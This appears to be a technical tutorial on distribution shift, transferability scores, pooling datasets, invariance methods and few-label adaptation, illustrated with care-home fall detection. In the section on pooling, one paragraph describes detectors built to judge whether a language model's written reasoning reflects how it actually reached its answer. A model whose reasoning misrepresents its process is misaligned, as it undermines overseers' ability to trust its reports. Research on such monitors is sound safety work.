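The middle bracket measures the performance lost because the relation between input and label changed, since only the labels change there. The outer two measure the performance lost because the inputs changed. The first is large when the target has more of the cases that were already hard in the source, and the last is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in the source.

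Cai and colleagues define the distribution of common inputs as having density proportional to pq/(p + q), where p and q are the densities of an input in the source and target. The classifier that distinguishes source from target supplies the weights needed to match each dataset to this distribution. If it was trained on equal numbers of examples from each side, every source example is weighted by its predicted probability of being from the target, and every target example by its predicted probability of being from the source.

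Suppose lighting is the only thing that differs between clips:

| | Bright clips | Dark clips |
|---|---|---|
| Share of source | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target | 20% | 80% |
| Model's error in source | 5% | 20% |
| Model's error in target | 10% | 30% |

The error rises by 18 points, from 8% in the source to 26% in the target. On the common inputs, which are half bright and half dark, the error is 12.5% with source labels and 20% with target labels. The larger share of dark clips in the common inputs than in the source therefore accounts for 4.5 points of the rise, the changed relation between inputs and labels for 7.5, and the further shift towards dark clips in the target for 6.

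Cai and colleagues tested the method on shifts they had built, using US census data to predict who has a job. A model trained on data from West Virginia, without education as an input, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70% without training on Maryland labels.

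In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to everyone. The method attributed most of the loss to the last bracketed term, which suggests collecting data on older people. Doing so raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When the training data included older people but over-represented young ones, the first bracketed term grew, which suggests reweighting the existing data. Reweighting raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

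They also used the method to study a failure on satellite images. A network trained to make its source and target features indistinguishable was no more accurate on the target than an ordinary one. It lost less accuracy to changes in the inputs, but much more to changes in how features relate to labels.

The split is less reliable when the datasets overlap less. At a classifier error of 8%, only about three of 40 labelled target clips look more like source clips than target clips, so the estimate for the changed relation depends heavily on those three. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) provides formal tests for changes in the inputs, the labels and the relation between them, with test statistics that are comparable across the types of shift. These tests can detect a change that does not worsen the model's performance, whereas Cai and colleagues measure only the loss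 in performance.

### Which shift is more common in tables

For data in tables, such as census or hospital records, the changed relation between inputs and labels usually lowers accuracy more than the changed inputs do. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the split to census and traffic data from different states and cities. They found 169 source-target pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these, the changed relation accounted for over half of the drop.

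They also tested 22 algorithms with 200 settings each to see whether models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. R² in the table is the share of the variation in target accuracy that source accuracy explains.

| Task and shift | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed relation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
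| Taxi data, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, younger to older (constructed) | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Source accuracy was a good guide in the two cases where changed inputs dominated and a poor one in the others. A builder who expects concept shift should therefore not use it to choose between models.

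Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables are the main cause. In the Puerto Rico case, they trained one income model on each dataset and fitted a shallow decision tree to find where the two models disagreed most, which was on college-educated people working roughly full-time in fields such as management, finance and law. Adding a variable for how well a person speaks English cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. When only a few target labels can be collected, they also recommend collecting them in the region where the relation has changed rather than evenly.

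*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), a follow-up with 7,650 source-target pairs, also attributes the shifts to missing variables. It contrasts tables with images, where people usually agree on the label and changed inputs are the more common problem. Fall detection is probably closer to the image case, if the home and the public datasets define a fall the same way.

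### When more source data raise the target error

Source data can be worse than no data at all, not just less useful than target data, when their relation between inputs and labels differs from the target's. *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2024) shows when this happens in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero.

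Suppose the source labels are β_S · x plus noise and the target labels are β_T · x plus noise, where x is a list of uncorrelated features with variance 1. The inputs have the same distribution in both datasets, so this is pure concept shift. Two numbers describe it:

- cos θ = (β_S · β_T)/(|β_S| |β_T|) is the alignment, or how far the two sets of coefficients point the same way.
- κ = |β_T|/|β_S| is the scale, or how strong the effects are in the target compared with the source.

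With no data, the penalty sets every coefficient to zero and the model always predicts zero. Leaving out the noise in the target labels, its squared error on the target is

|β_T|² = κ² |β_S|².

With unlimited source data, the model learns β_S exactly, and its error on the target is

|β_S − β_T|² = (1 − 2κ cos θ + κ²) |β_S|².

The error with unlimited source data minus the error with no data is (1 − 2κ cos θ) |β_S|². Unlimited source data are therefore better than no data only if κ cos θ is above 1/2.

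To cover the amounts of source data between the two endpoints, Nguyen and colleagues take the limit of many features and many examples and set the penalty to the best value for the source task. The target error then either only falls or only rises as source data accumulate, so comparing the endpoints is enough to show whether source data help. Adding source data always helps above the boundary and always hurts below it. The amount of noise affects how fast the error changes but not where the boundary lies.

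Geometrically, κ cos θ is how far β_T extends in the direction of β_S, as a fraction of the length of β_S. At 1/2, the target coefficients are equally far from the source coefficients and from zero. These are the errors in units of |β_S|²:

| κ | θ | κ cos θ | No data | Unlimited source data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| 1 | 60° | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
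| 1 | 75° | 0.26 | 1.00 | 1.48 |
| 0.4 | 0° | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |

In the last row, the source model has the right direction but overstates every effect. Multiplying its predictions by 0.4 would make them perfect. A wrong scale doesn't change the ranking of predictions, so it wouldn't affect a classifier's AUROC. The exact value of 1/2 is specific to squared error.

In this setting, a builder can estimate κ cos θ without estimating each target coefficient, by regressing the target labels on the predictions of a well-trained source model and taking the slope. If the noise variance equals |β_S|² and κ is 1, 50 target labels give the slope a standard error of about 0.19 near the boundary, which is enough to distinguish a slope of 1 from one of 0.5, but not 0.6 from 0.5.

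The pattern is more complicated when some features vary more than others, because a model learns the high-variance features first. If only the low-variance features relate to the labels differently in the target, and the difference is large, target error falls at first and then rises as the model learns them. If the high-variance features are the ones that differ, error can rise before it falls. A short trial with a little source data could therefore be misleading about whether adding more would help.

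Nguyen and colleagues checked the theory on small transformers. Each one read a series of labelled examples that followed the source relation, then predicted a label that followed the target relation. With 32 features, the errors closely matched the formula. Longer series helped when the shift was weak and hurt when it was strong.

They also trained simple classifiers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing). In the test images, they shuffled the lower-variance components between images, which broke those components' link to the labels. When they left few components intact, classifiers trained on more images had lower test accuracy. These checks support the general pattern in classification, but not the specific value of 1/2.

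The boundary compares source training with no training, so it can't be used to decide when to prefer target labels. At 45° and equal scale, source data help, but even an unlimited amount leaves an error of 0.59. With 32 features and noise variance equal to |β_S|², ordinary least squares on 88 target labels does better. Below the boundary, β_S is also a worse starting point than zero for a model initialised from the source. Enough target training can still overcome a bad start, whereas a pooled model keeps the bias.

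### What transferability scores compute

A builder with many candidate source models may not want to fine-tune them all. Transferability scores are meant to rank the candidates with little compute, usually from a labelled target sample.

LEEP (log expected empirical predictor) needs only the source model's output probabilities. It runs the model on each target example and notes how the predicted source classes z go together with the true target labels y. That gives an estimate P(y | z). The score, which *Transfer Risk Map* (2025) adapts to medical image segmentation, is the average over n target examples of

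log Σ_z P(y_i | z) p_z(x_i),

where p_z(x_i) is the model's probability for source class z on example i. Suppose half of the target clips are falls and a source model gives "fall" a probability of 0.8 on every real fall and 0.2 on everything else. Then P(fall | "fall") is 0.8, each true label gets a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and LEEP is −0.39. Guessing would give −0.69. A model with the two probabilities swapped gets the same −0.39, because LEEP measures how informative the outputs are and not whether they are right. That suits a model that will get a new head, but not one that will run unchanged.

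LogME (logarithm of maximum evidence) uses the model's features instead of its outputs. It fits a Bayesian linear model from the features to the target labels (Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh, 2025, *Benchmarking Transferability*). The score is the probability of the labels averaged over all possible weights, which makes it less prone to overfitting than a score based on the single best set of weights.

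The optimal-transport dataset distance, introduced in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport* (2020), compares two labelled datasets directly and needs no trained model. It finds the cheapest way to turn one dataset into the other by moving examples. *Generating Synthetic Datasets by Interpolating along Generalized Geodesics* (2023) gives the cost of moving an example with input x and label y to one with input x′ and label y′ as

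‖x − x′‖² + W²(α_y, α_y′),

where α_y is the distribution of all inputs with label y, and W is itself a transport distance. Two labels are thus close if their examples look alike, so the method works even when the datasets have no classes in common. A common shortcut, described in *Dataset Dynamics via Gradient Flows in Probability Space* (2020), treats each class as a Gaussian, so that W has a closed formula. *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025) offers a variant that projects each labelled example to a single number. Since only the look of each class matters, two datasets with the same inputs and the labels "fall" and "non-fall" swapped are at distance zero.

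### How reliable the scores are

Researchers usually judge a score by Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs the score ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one about 0. A weighted version gives more importance to the best models.

Some transferability scores rank models well. In *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (2025), LogME reached a τ of about 0.83 on two sets of surgical video. On the same videos, TransRate had a τ of about −0.19, so it tended to rank worse models higher. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator of Transferability* (2025) tests a much simpler method, which classifies each target example by its nearest neighbours in the source model's feature space. Its weighted τ was 0.90 for relative transfer performance, against 0.74 for the next-best score. For absolute performance,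 the highest weighted τ for any score was only 0.67.

Other evaluations suggest that the usual tests make the scores look better than they are. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (Singh, Hess and Vanschoren, 2025) examined a standard benchmark of 11 image networks. Using the same ranking for every target, based mainly on network size, gave an average weighted τ of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best of the real scores. The size of a difference in scores was also a poor guide to the difference in accuracy. On one dataset of pet photographs, the same LogME difference could correspond to an accuracy gap of 0.5 or 2.5 points.

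Most of these benchmarks vary the network and keep the source dataset fixed, usually ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When Kazemi and colleagues pretrained the networks on other image collections, LogME's average weighted τ fell from 0.53 to between 0.21 and 0.40. The care home's problem is closer to choosing between source datasets for one fixed network, which neither study tests directly.

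Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, did test that choice. They used seven scores, including LEEP and LogME, to rank 13 possible source datasets for each of eight medical targets, with one network type throughout. The rankings agreed poorly with the results of actual fine-tuning on every target, even when the scores used all the training labels.

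Small samples made the rankings unstable. One target dataset has 546 breast ultrasound images for training, so a 5% sample contains about 27. Across five such samples, LogME ranked a source dataset of blood-cell images first four times and last once, while LEEP ranked it last every time. A care home with 20 or 30 labelled clips has much the same problem.

Part of the disagreement comes from variation in the fine-tuning results. One blood-cell source ranked 3rd, 6th or 10th for breast ultrasound, depending on the target sample. Another source ranked 2nd or 11th, depending on whether the researchers used accuracy or AUROC. On some targets the sources gave nearly the same results, so even a correct ranking would have been of little use.

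A high rank also doesn't mean that using a source is better than using none. Claßen and colleagues found that, on three sets of abdominal CT images, existing models trained only on the target slightly outperformed all of the team's fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence of negative transfer because the training set-ups differed, but none of the seven scores is designed to detect negative transfer.

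## Training for a target that has no labels

When the care home installs its cameras, it has no labelled clips of its own, so nobody can measure how well a detector works there. Clips held back at random from the nine public collections are a poor substitute, because the training clips show the same cameras, rooms and actors. The only reliable test available is to treat each collection in turn as the target, training on the other eight and testing on the one left out, as Ryu and Jung did.

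### What leaving out a dataset can reveal

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) states the assumption behind this test, that the source datasets and the target are all drawn from one larger population of datasets. Under that assumption, the mean held-out score estimates the expected score on a new dataset from that population. The estimate is probably slightly too low, because each held-out score comes from a model trained on eight datasets and the final model trains on nine.

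A single site's score can be far from the mean. Suppose the nine held-out AUROCs average 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.08. The standard error of the mean is 0.03, but a 95% prediction interval for a tenth site runs from 0.61 to 0.99 if the scores are roughly normal. Even without that assumption, a tenth site from the same population has about a one in ten chance of scoring below all nine.

The care home isn't really from the same population as the public collections. Most of those are staged, so leaving out one staged collection and training on the others can't show how much worse a model trained on staged data does on real data. Only leaving out the collection of web accidents tests that, and it gives a single score.

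It also matters what exactly the builder leaves out. Oppelt, Foltyn and colleagues (2026), in *REVELIO*, predicted from heart, skin and eye-tracking signals whether a person was doing an easy or a demanding task. Their 83 participants came from two studies, one with a driving simulator and one with two video games. Both studies included the same memory test. These are the AUROCs for people the model had not seen:

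| Target task | Trained on that task | Task left out | Whole study left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking game | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Flying game | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Driving | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

Scores fell by 0.06 to 0.09 when one game was left out, but the training data still included the other game and the memory test, which were recorded in the same study. When the researchers left out the whole study, the scores for both games fell close to guessing. Even on the memory test, switching to the other study lowered the score by 0.09 to 0.22. A care home will have new cameras as well as new residents, so if one laboratory recorded two of the fall collections, the builder should leave out both together.

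If the builder also uses the held-out scores to choose the learning rate or the network, those scores are no longer a fair estimate, because the winning setting will have scored well partly by luck. A fair estimate requires leaving out a second dataset for choosing settings. With nine datasets there are 36 pairs to leave out, so each setting requires training 36 models. Testing the chosen settings then requires nine final models in total. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, and that published results may sometimes depend on settings chosen with the test data.

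### Whether more datasets help

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026) tested whether a model trained on more datasets does better on a new one. They used three public sets of eye photographs, ACRIMA, ORIGA and RIM-ONE DL, with 485 to 705 images each. They fine-tuned five standard image networks on each dataset and on each pair of datasets, then tested them on the datasets left out, and ran everything three times with different random seeds.

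Networks trained on one dataset had a mean AUROC of 0.913 on held-out images from that dataset and 0.702 on the other two. Networks trained on two datasets averaged 0.695 on the third, which is 0.048 lower than training on the better of the two alone and 0.034 higher than training on the worse. On average, pooling did about as well as picking one of the two at random, but its results varied less.

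A builder would naturally want to pick the better source instead. The most obvious way to do so, without target labels, is to compare how well each source's model does on held-out images from its own dataset. In this study, that would have picked the worse source for all three targets:

| Target | Source with the higher score on its own images | Other source | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACRIMA | RIM-ONE DL: 0.635 | ORIGA: 0.742 | 0.697 |
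| ORIGA | ACRIMA: 0.702 | RIM-ONE DL: 0.716 | 0.717 |
| RIM-ONE DL | ACRIMA: 0.660 | ORIGA: 0.758 | 0.671 |

Networks scored 0.998 on ACRIMA's own images, perhaps because they learned cues peculiar to that dataset. Pooling therefore helps protect against a bad source, which a builder can't recognise reliably without target labels. However, training on the better source alone would have scored 0.048 higher than pooling.

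Three small datasets aren't enough to establish how large that loss in performance usually is. The study's confidence intervals reflect only the randomness of training, not variation between datasets. A large benefit from pooling is still unlikely on these datasets, since the interval for the pooled model's score minus the average single-source score runs from −0.036 to 0.023.

Making the images look more alike helped more than pooling. Rahman and colleagues shifted the colours of every photograph to match the average of the source's training images, which requires no target labels. This raised the mean AUROC on other datasets from 0.702 to 0.755. Using strong random colour changes during training instead raised it to 0.754. The team tried five such changes and identified the best two only afterwards, so the gains may be somewhat overstated.

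On a fourth dataset, G1020, every model scored between 0.49 and 0.50 on average, regardless of the sources or colour treatment. Networks trained on G1020 itself reached only 0.52, so a held-out score near 0.5 can mean that the labels are hard to predict from the images rather than that transfer has failed.

A pool usually has both more examples and more variety than a single source, and Oppelt and colleagues measured the two effects separately. First they cut the pooled training data down to the size of each single source, so that only variety differed. Variety raised the AUROC by 0.25 to 0.51 when the single source was driving, which transfers badly to other tasks, and lowered it by 0.10 to 0.17 when driving was the target. In all other comparisons the average effect was only 0.02 to 0.03. They then restored the pool to full size without changing its variety, which made an average difference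 of 0.004. The full pool significantly beat the best single source in only one of eight comparisons, so in these very different data, too, pooling served mainly as insurance against choosing a poor source.

Variety in the training data appears to have helped in a study of language models. In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to judge whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. Detectors trained on one model and tested on another had AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.66, with the best results between models of the same family. Detectors trained on three or four models reached 0.65 on unfamiliar models, and the gap between familiar and unfamiliar models narrowed from 0.18 to 0.14. Training on several models therefore worked about as well as training on a close relative of the target, and didn't require knowing which model that was. Variety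 alone doesn't explain the gain, because the training also included penalties on features specific to one model, and one of these penalties contributed most.

### How pooling creates a false clue

Adding a dataset can do harm even if all its labels are correct. Suppose hospitals A and B each have 1,000 chest X-rays, and 50% of those at A but 5% of those at B come from patients with a disease. At both hospitals, a visible sign appears in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. The hospitals use different scanners, and each scanner leaves a recognisable mark on the image.

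A model trained on both hospitals lowers its loss by using the mark as well as the sign. At hospital A, the odds of disease are 1 to 1 before looking at the sign, and the sign multiplies them by 4. At hospital B they start at 1 to 19. The best predictions on the pooled data are:

| | Sign present | Sign absent |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A | 80% | 20% |
| Scanner B | 17% | 1% |

A patient from hospital A without the sign now gets a higher score than a patient from hospital B with it. On new patients from both hospitals combined, the pooled model has an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the sign alone. Within either hospital, the model's AUROC is still 0.80, because all the patients there have the same scanner mark.

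Suppose a third hospital has both types of scanner and sends patients to them regardless of disease. The pooled model's AUROC there is 0.65. A model trained only on hospital A would score 0.80, because the scanner mark doesn't help predict disease within hospital A and the model wouldn't have learned to use it. The usual validation on held-out patients from the source hospitals would have favoured the pooled model.

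The pooled model is also worse at detecting disease at hospital B, whose data it was trained on. With an alarm threshold of 50%, it flags no one there, while the model trained only on hospital A would flag 80% of B's diseased patients. A lower threshold for hospital B would solve this problem but would not fix the ranking at the third hospital.

Leaving out one dataset at a time doesn't reveal the false clue in this example. With two sources, the model in each test trains on a single hospital, where the scanner mark carries no information, so both held-out scores are 0.80. With more sources, the clue is present during training, but testing on a held-out hospital with only one scanner still may not reveal the harm.

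Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, looked for this effect in four public chest X-ray datasets. They trained networks to detect one of nine labels, first on one dataset and then on two. They tested each network on the same two datasets and recorded accuracy separately for positive and negative cases from each dataset. Adding the second dataset lowered the worst of these four accuracies in 47 of 108 cases, even though half of the test data came from that dataset.

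In 37 of the 47 cases, the results were consistent with the model using an image's dataset of origin as a clue to the disease. Accuracy rose for the groups that a guess based on origin alone would get right and fell for the other two. The losses tended to be larger when the disease was rarer in the added dataset. Origin is also an easy false clue to learn. From an 8 by 8 pixel patch at the centre of an image, a network could tell two of the datasets from the other two with 99.6% accuracy. Accuracy depends on the alarm threshold, though, so a new threshold might repair some of the 47 losses.

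A common remedy is to equalise the disease rate across datasets, so that origin no longer predicts the label. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding negative examples from the dataset where the disease was rarer. In 45 of the 47 cases where adding data had hurt, balancing raised the worst accuracy, and in 33 of those the balanced pair beat the single dataset. But balancing made 26 of the other 61 cases worse, probably because it throws away data. In the two-hospital example, it would discard 900 of hospital B's 950 healthy patients. Giving the healthy patients there less weight in the loss removes the same correlation and keeps the images, though Compton and colleagues did not test this.

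A pool of fall videos could have the same problem. If nearly every clip in the web collection shows a fall while the staged collections are more mixed, a detector can learn that shaky phone footage means a fall. The share of falls in each collection is worth checking before pooling.

### Choosing which datasets to add

A builder who can't identify the best source may still be able to exclude poor ones. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) predicted intensive care deaths at 12 US hospitals, using 1,500 training patients from each. Adding one particular hospital's patients to the target hospital's own data raised the AUROC by 0.08 at one target and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

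They then ranked the other hospitals by similarity to the target, measured by how hard it was for a classifier to tell their patients from the target's. For one target hospital, training on its own data alone gave an AUROC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar instead lowered it to 0.826.

The same similarity score can be used when the target has no labels, because it worked equally well with patient inputs alone. But it only weakly predicts how much performance a model loses when moved from one hospital to another. The correlation was −0.30, so the score explains about 9% of the variation.

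Later work from the same research group suggests that similarity is an even weaker predictor of whether added data will help. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) measured accuracy for each ethnic group in the same collection of hospitals. At one hospital, adding data from any other hospital raised accuracy overall and for Black and White patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Neither similarity to the target nor the number of patients from a group in the added data predicted whether that group would benefit.

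Accuracy fell as the gap grew between the share of patients a model predicted would die and the share who died. This is partly arithmetic. If a model predicts death for 15% of patients and 5% die, at least 10% of its predictions must be wrong.

A care home that keeps an incident log can use that arithmetic without any labelled clips. If a detector would raise 30 alarms a week in a home that records 20 falls a year, at least 1,540 of its 1,560 alarms a year are false, assuming the log is complete. The check can rule out a bad model or threshold, but it can't confirm a good one, because even if a detector raised only 20 alarms a year, they could all be false.

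### Forcing features to be the same in every source

If a model can learn the dataset of origin, an appealing solution is to remove that information from its features. Invariance methods do this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × penalty for differences between datasets,

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The best-known versions are:

- DANN (domain-adversarial neural network) trains a second network to guess the dataset from the features, and trains the features to make that guess fail.
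- CORAL (correlation alignment) matches the means and covariances of the features across datasets.
- C-DANN works like DANN, but matches the features separately within each class.
- IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features on which the same linear classifier is best in every dataset.

In the two-hospital example, DANN's penalty would push the scanner mark out of the features, as intended. But it would also discourage features that encode the sign of disease, because the sign appears in 50% of patients at hospital A and only 23% at hospital B. The sign is more common at A only because more of A's patients are ill.

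As in the earlier fall example, making the features match exactly would force the two error rates to sum to at least the difference in class frequencies, which is 45 percentage points here. A weaker penalty forces less error. Luo and Ren restate a lower bound on the combined error that falls to zero once the features differ between datasets as much as the class frequencies do.

C-DANN avoids this problem, because the sign appears in 80% of diseased patients at both hospitals. IRM still has the problem, because a patient with the sign has an 80% chance of disease at hospital A and a 17% chance at hospital B, so no single classifier based on the sign is best at both. Equalising the disease rates first would remove the conflict.

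Differences in labelling rules cause problems even for C-DANN. Suppose a person already on the floor is labelled as a fall in one collection but not in another. The clips labelled as falls should then look different in the two collections, and forcing their features to match makes the model less likely to represent people on the floor at all.

Plain pooling isn't ideal in that situation either. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that when the relation between inputs and labels differs across sources, a model that also uses information about the dataset can do strictly better than one that ignores it. To use such a model in a new care home, someone must describe the home in the same terms as the training datasets, such as whether its staff count people already on the floor.

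A penalty can also do harm just by competing with the prediction loss. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that many methods increase error on the sources too much when they make features similar, which hurts performance on both familiar and new datasets. It proposes reducing the penalty only as far as possible without raising the prediction loss.

### How invariance methods compare with plain pooling

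Until 2020, papers on invariance methods regularly reported large gains, but they used different networks, image augmentations and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a common test, DomainBed, to compare plain pooling with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. They trained 45,900 networks and gave every method the same number of tries at finding good settings. Carefully tuned plain pooling matched or beat the alternatives on average.

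One of the datasets, PACS, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the test is to recognise objects in a style left out of training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reprints results from the published benchmark. Plain pooling was 85.5% accurate, CORAL 86.2%, DANN 83.7% and IRM 83.5%. C-DANN, which matches features within each class, had the lowest accuracy of the five, 82.6%, despite its theoretical advantage.

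More recent results are mostly consistent with this. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* cites a 2025 finding that ERM++, a better-tuned version of plain pooling, beat all recent methods on DomainBed.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and compared plain pooling with eight specialised methods, only some of which try to equalise features. These are mean accuracies on datasets left out of training, in percent, where the kitchen and mixed-actor figures are for video with sound:

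| Task | Plain pooling | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions in three kitchens | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Faults in motors | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in videos | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal and stress that no method is best in every case. The method that did best on the kitchen data came last on the motor data. A builder can't know in advance which method will do best, so the third column overstates what they could expect in practice.

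Their results are better for specialised methods than that summary suggests. Three of the eight had a higher mean accuracy than plain pooling in all ten combinations of task and input types. One of them, JAT, which is closely related to DANN, gained 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points. MOOSA had the largest consistent gains, from 1.0 to 8.3 points. It gives the network extra exercises, such as predicting the features of one kind of input from another, rather than trying to equalise features across datasets.

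Plain pooling is therefore a sensible default for a target without labels. A specialised method is worth using only if it beats plain pooling on most of the datasets when each is held out in turn. On every task in the table, training on the target's own data improved accuracy more than the best specialised method did, and on the motors it nearly eliminated the errors.

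## Adapting the shared model with a few target labels

A 50-bed home has about five labelled falls after three months and about twenty after a year. Staff can use them to adapt the source-trained model that has been running since installation. They could change only the alarm threshold, or retrain anything from the head to the whole network.

### Moving the alarm threshold

Moving the threshold corrects for label shift and for scores that run too high or too low at the new site, but it leaves the AUROC unchanged.

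Setting the detector's threshold takes few labels because it is a single number. Suppose the home sets it just below the lowest score among its n labelled falls. If future falls resemble those, the detector will catch n/(n + 1) of them on average, and the chance that it catches less than a share r of them is rⁿ. With five labelled falls, it catches 83% on average, with a 5% chance of catching fewer than 55%. With twenty, it catches 95% on average, with a 5% chance of catching fewer than 86%. The home can then use its plentiful non-fall clips to estimate how many false alarms that threshold would cause.

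Ryu and Jung also tried setting the threshold without labels, using three vision-language models (networks that take both images and text). Balanced accuracy, the average of recall on falls and recall on non-falls, was 0.797 at the usual threshold of 0.5. Setting the threshold to the mean target score raised it to 0.837, and the best threshold in hindsight gave 0.882. The mean-score rule would probably fail in a real corridor. Falls make up 45% of these clips, so the mean lies between the scores for falls and non-falls. With one fall in a thousand windows, the mean would lie among the non-fall scores, and many non-falls would set off an alarm.

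Changing the threshold can't fix a model that doesn't reliably score falls above non-falls. On AI-Hub, a collection of staged falls under outdoor security cameras, Ryu and Jung set the threshold so that about 1% of non-fall windows passed it. The three source-trained models then caught only 30%, 51% and 52% of the falls. Even a 1% false-alarm rate is high, since a camera that scores a window every five seconds would raise about 170 false alarms a day.

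### Refitting the head

Refitting the head keeps the features and changes how the model combines them. This can correct some concept shift, such as a different rule for people already on the floor, if the features distinguish those people from everyone else. Refitting can't add information that the features lack.

The number of labels the head needs depends on how many features it uses. In the earlier example, 3,072 features each had a variance of 1 within each class, and the class averages were 5 units apart. A head that scores clips by their position along the line between the two sample averages would have an AUROC of about 0.69 with five clips per class, 0.83 with twenty and 0.97 with a hundred. If the head used only 20 combined features that carried all the separation, five clips per class would give an AUROC above 0.99.

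Real features seem to lie between these cases. CLIP-temporal, the only one of Ryu and Jung's detectors that trains just a head, reached about 0.91 using five clips per class from the target and no source training.

Features that suit everyday images may not suit a specialised task. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* reports that training only the head needed the fewest resources but had the lowest validation AUC, 59.5%, in its 2025 comparison. Having more labels is another reason to change the features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, cite an earlier comparison in which training only the head sometimes did better with very few examples, but fine-tuning the whole model did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

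### Low-rank adapters and full fine-tuning

A low-rank adapter changes the inside of a network while training few parameters. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + sBA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows and s is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers and r = 16, training adjusts 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In Ryu and Jung's three vision-language models, the adapters have 10.1 to 15.3 million parameters, less than 0.2% of each model, and take up about 40 to 60 megabytes. A company could therefore store one shared model and a separate adapter for each home.

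An adapter's position in the model determines what it can correct. Ryu and Jung attached theirs only to the language part of each model, so training could change how the model used the visual features but not the features themselves. Full fine-tuning can change both, so it can correct the most but also do the most damage. Changing the features might matter if the home's cameras hang from the ceiling and every source camera was mounted on a wall.

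The number of trainable parameters is a poor guide to how many labels these methods need. In the fall experiments, a head with 3,073 parameters and a network with 86.2 million both began to gain from target labels at around ten clips per class.

### Six fall detectors at four label budgets

For each fall collection, Ryu and Jung adapted six detectors trained on the other eight collections, using 5, 10 or 20 labelled clips per class or all of the collection's training clips (180 on average). Three of the detectors, Qwen, LLaVA and InternVL, are vision-language models with adapters. VideoMAE is a video network in which all the weights are trained. Pose-TCN is a small network that takes as input the positions of body joints found by a fixed pose detector. The sixth is CLIP-temporal.

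Each source-initialised detector had a target-only counterpart that started from the same generic pretrained parts and trained on the same target clips, in the same order and for the same number of updates. The experiments at the three small budgets used three samples of clips from each collection, three runs of each comparison and 26 updates per run.

The table shows how much higher the mean AUROC was with source initialisation than without it. An asterisk means that the 95% interval lies entirely above zero.

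| Detector | 5 per class | 10 per class | 20 per class | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +0.064* | +0.037* | +0.023* | +0.020* |
| LLaVA | +0.016 | +0.020* | +0.013* | +0.016* |
| InternVL | +0.007 | +0.012 | +0.008 | +0.006 |
| CLIP-temporal | +0.021* | +0.015* | +0.003 | −0.002 |
| VideoMAE | +0.057* | +0.040* | +0.038* | +0.007 |
| Pose-TCN | +0.109* | +0.065* | +0.048* | +0.021 |

For four of the six, the benefit was largest at five clips per class and shrank with more labels. LLaVA and InternVL showed no clear trend. For CLIP-temporal, the benefit disappeared once all the target clips were available.

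Because AUROC can't exceed 1, these differences understate how much source training helps a detector that is already good. One minus the AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one fall and one non-fall clip, that a detector ranks in the wrong order. For Qwen, source training cut that share by 46% with five clips per class and by 30% with all the clips.

### When adapting makes the model worse

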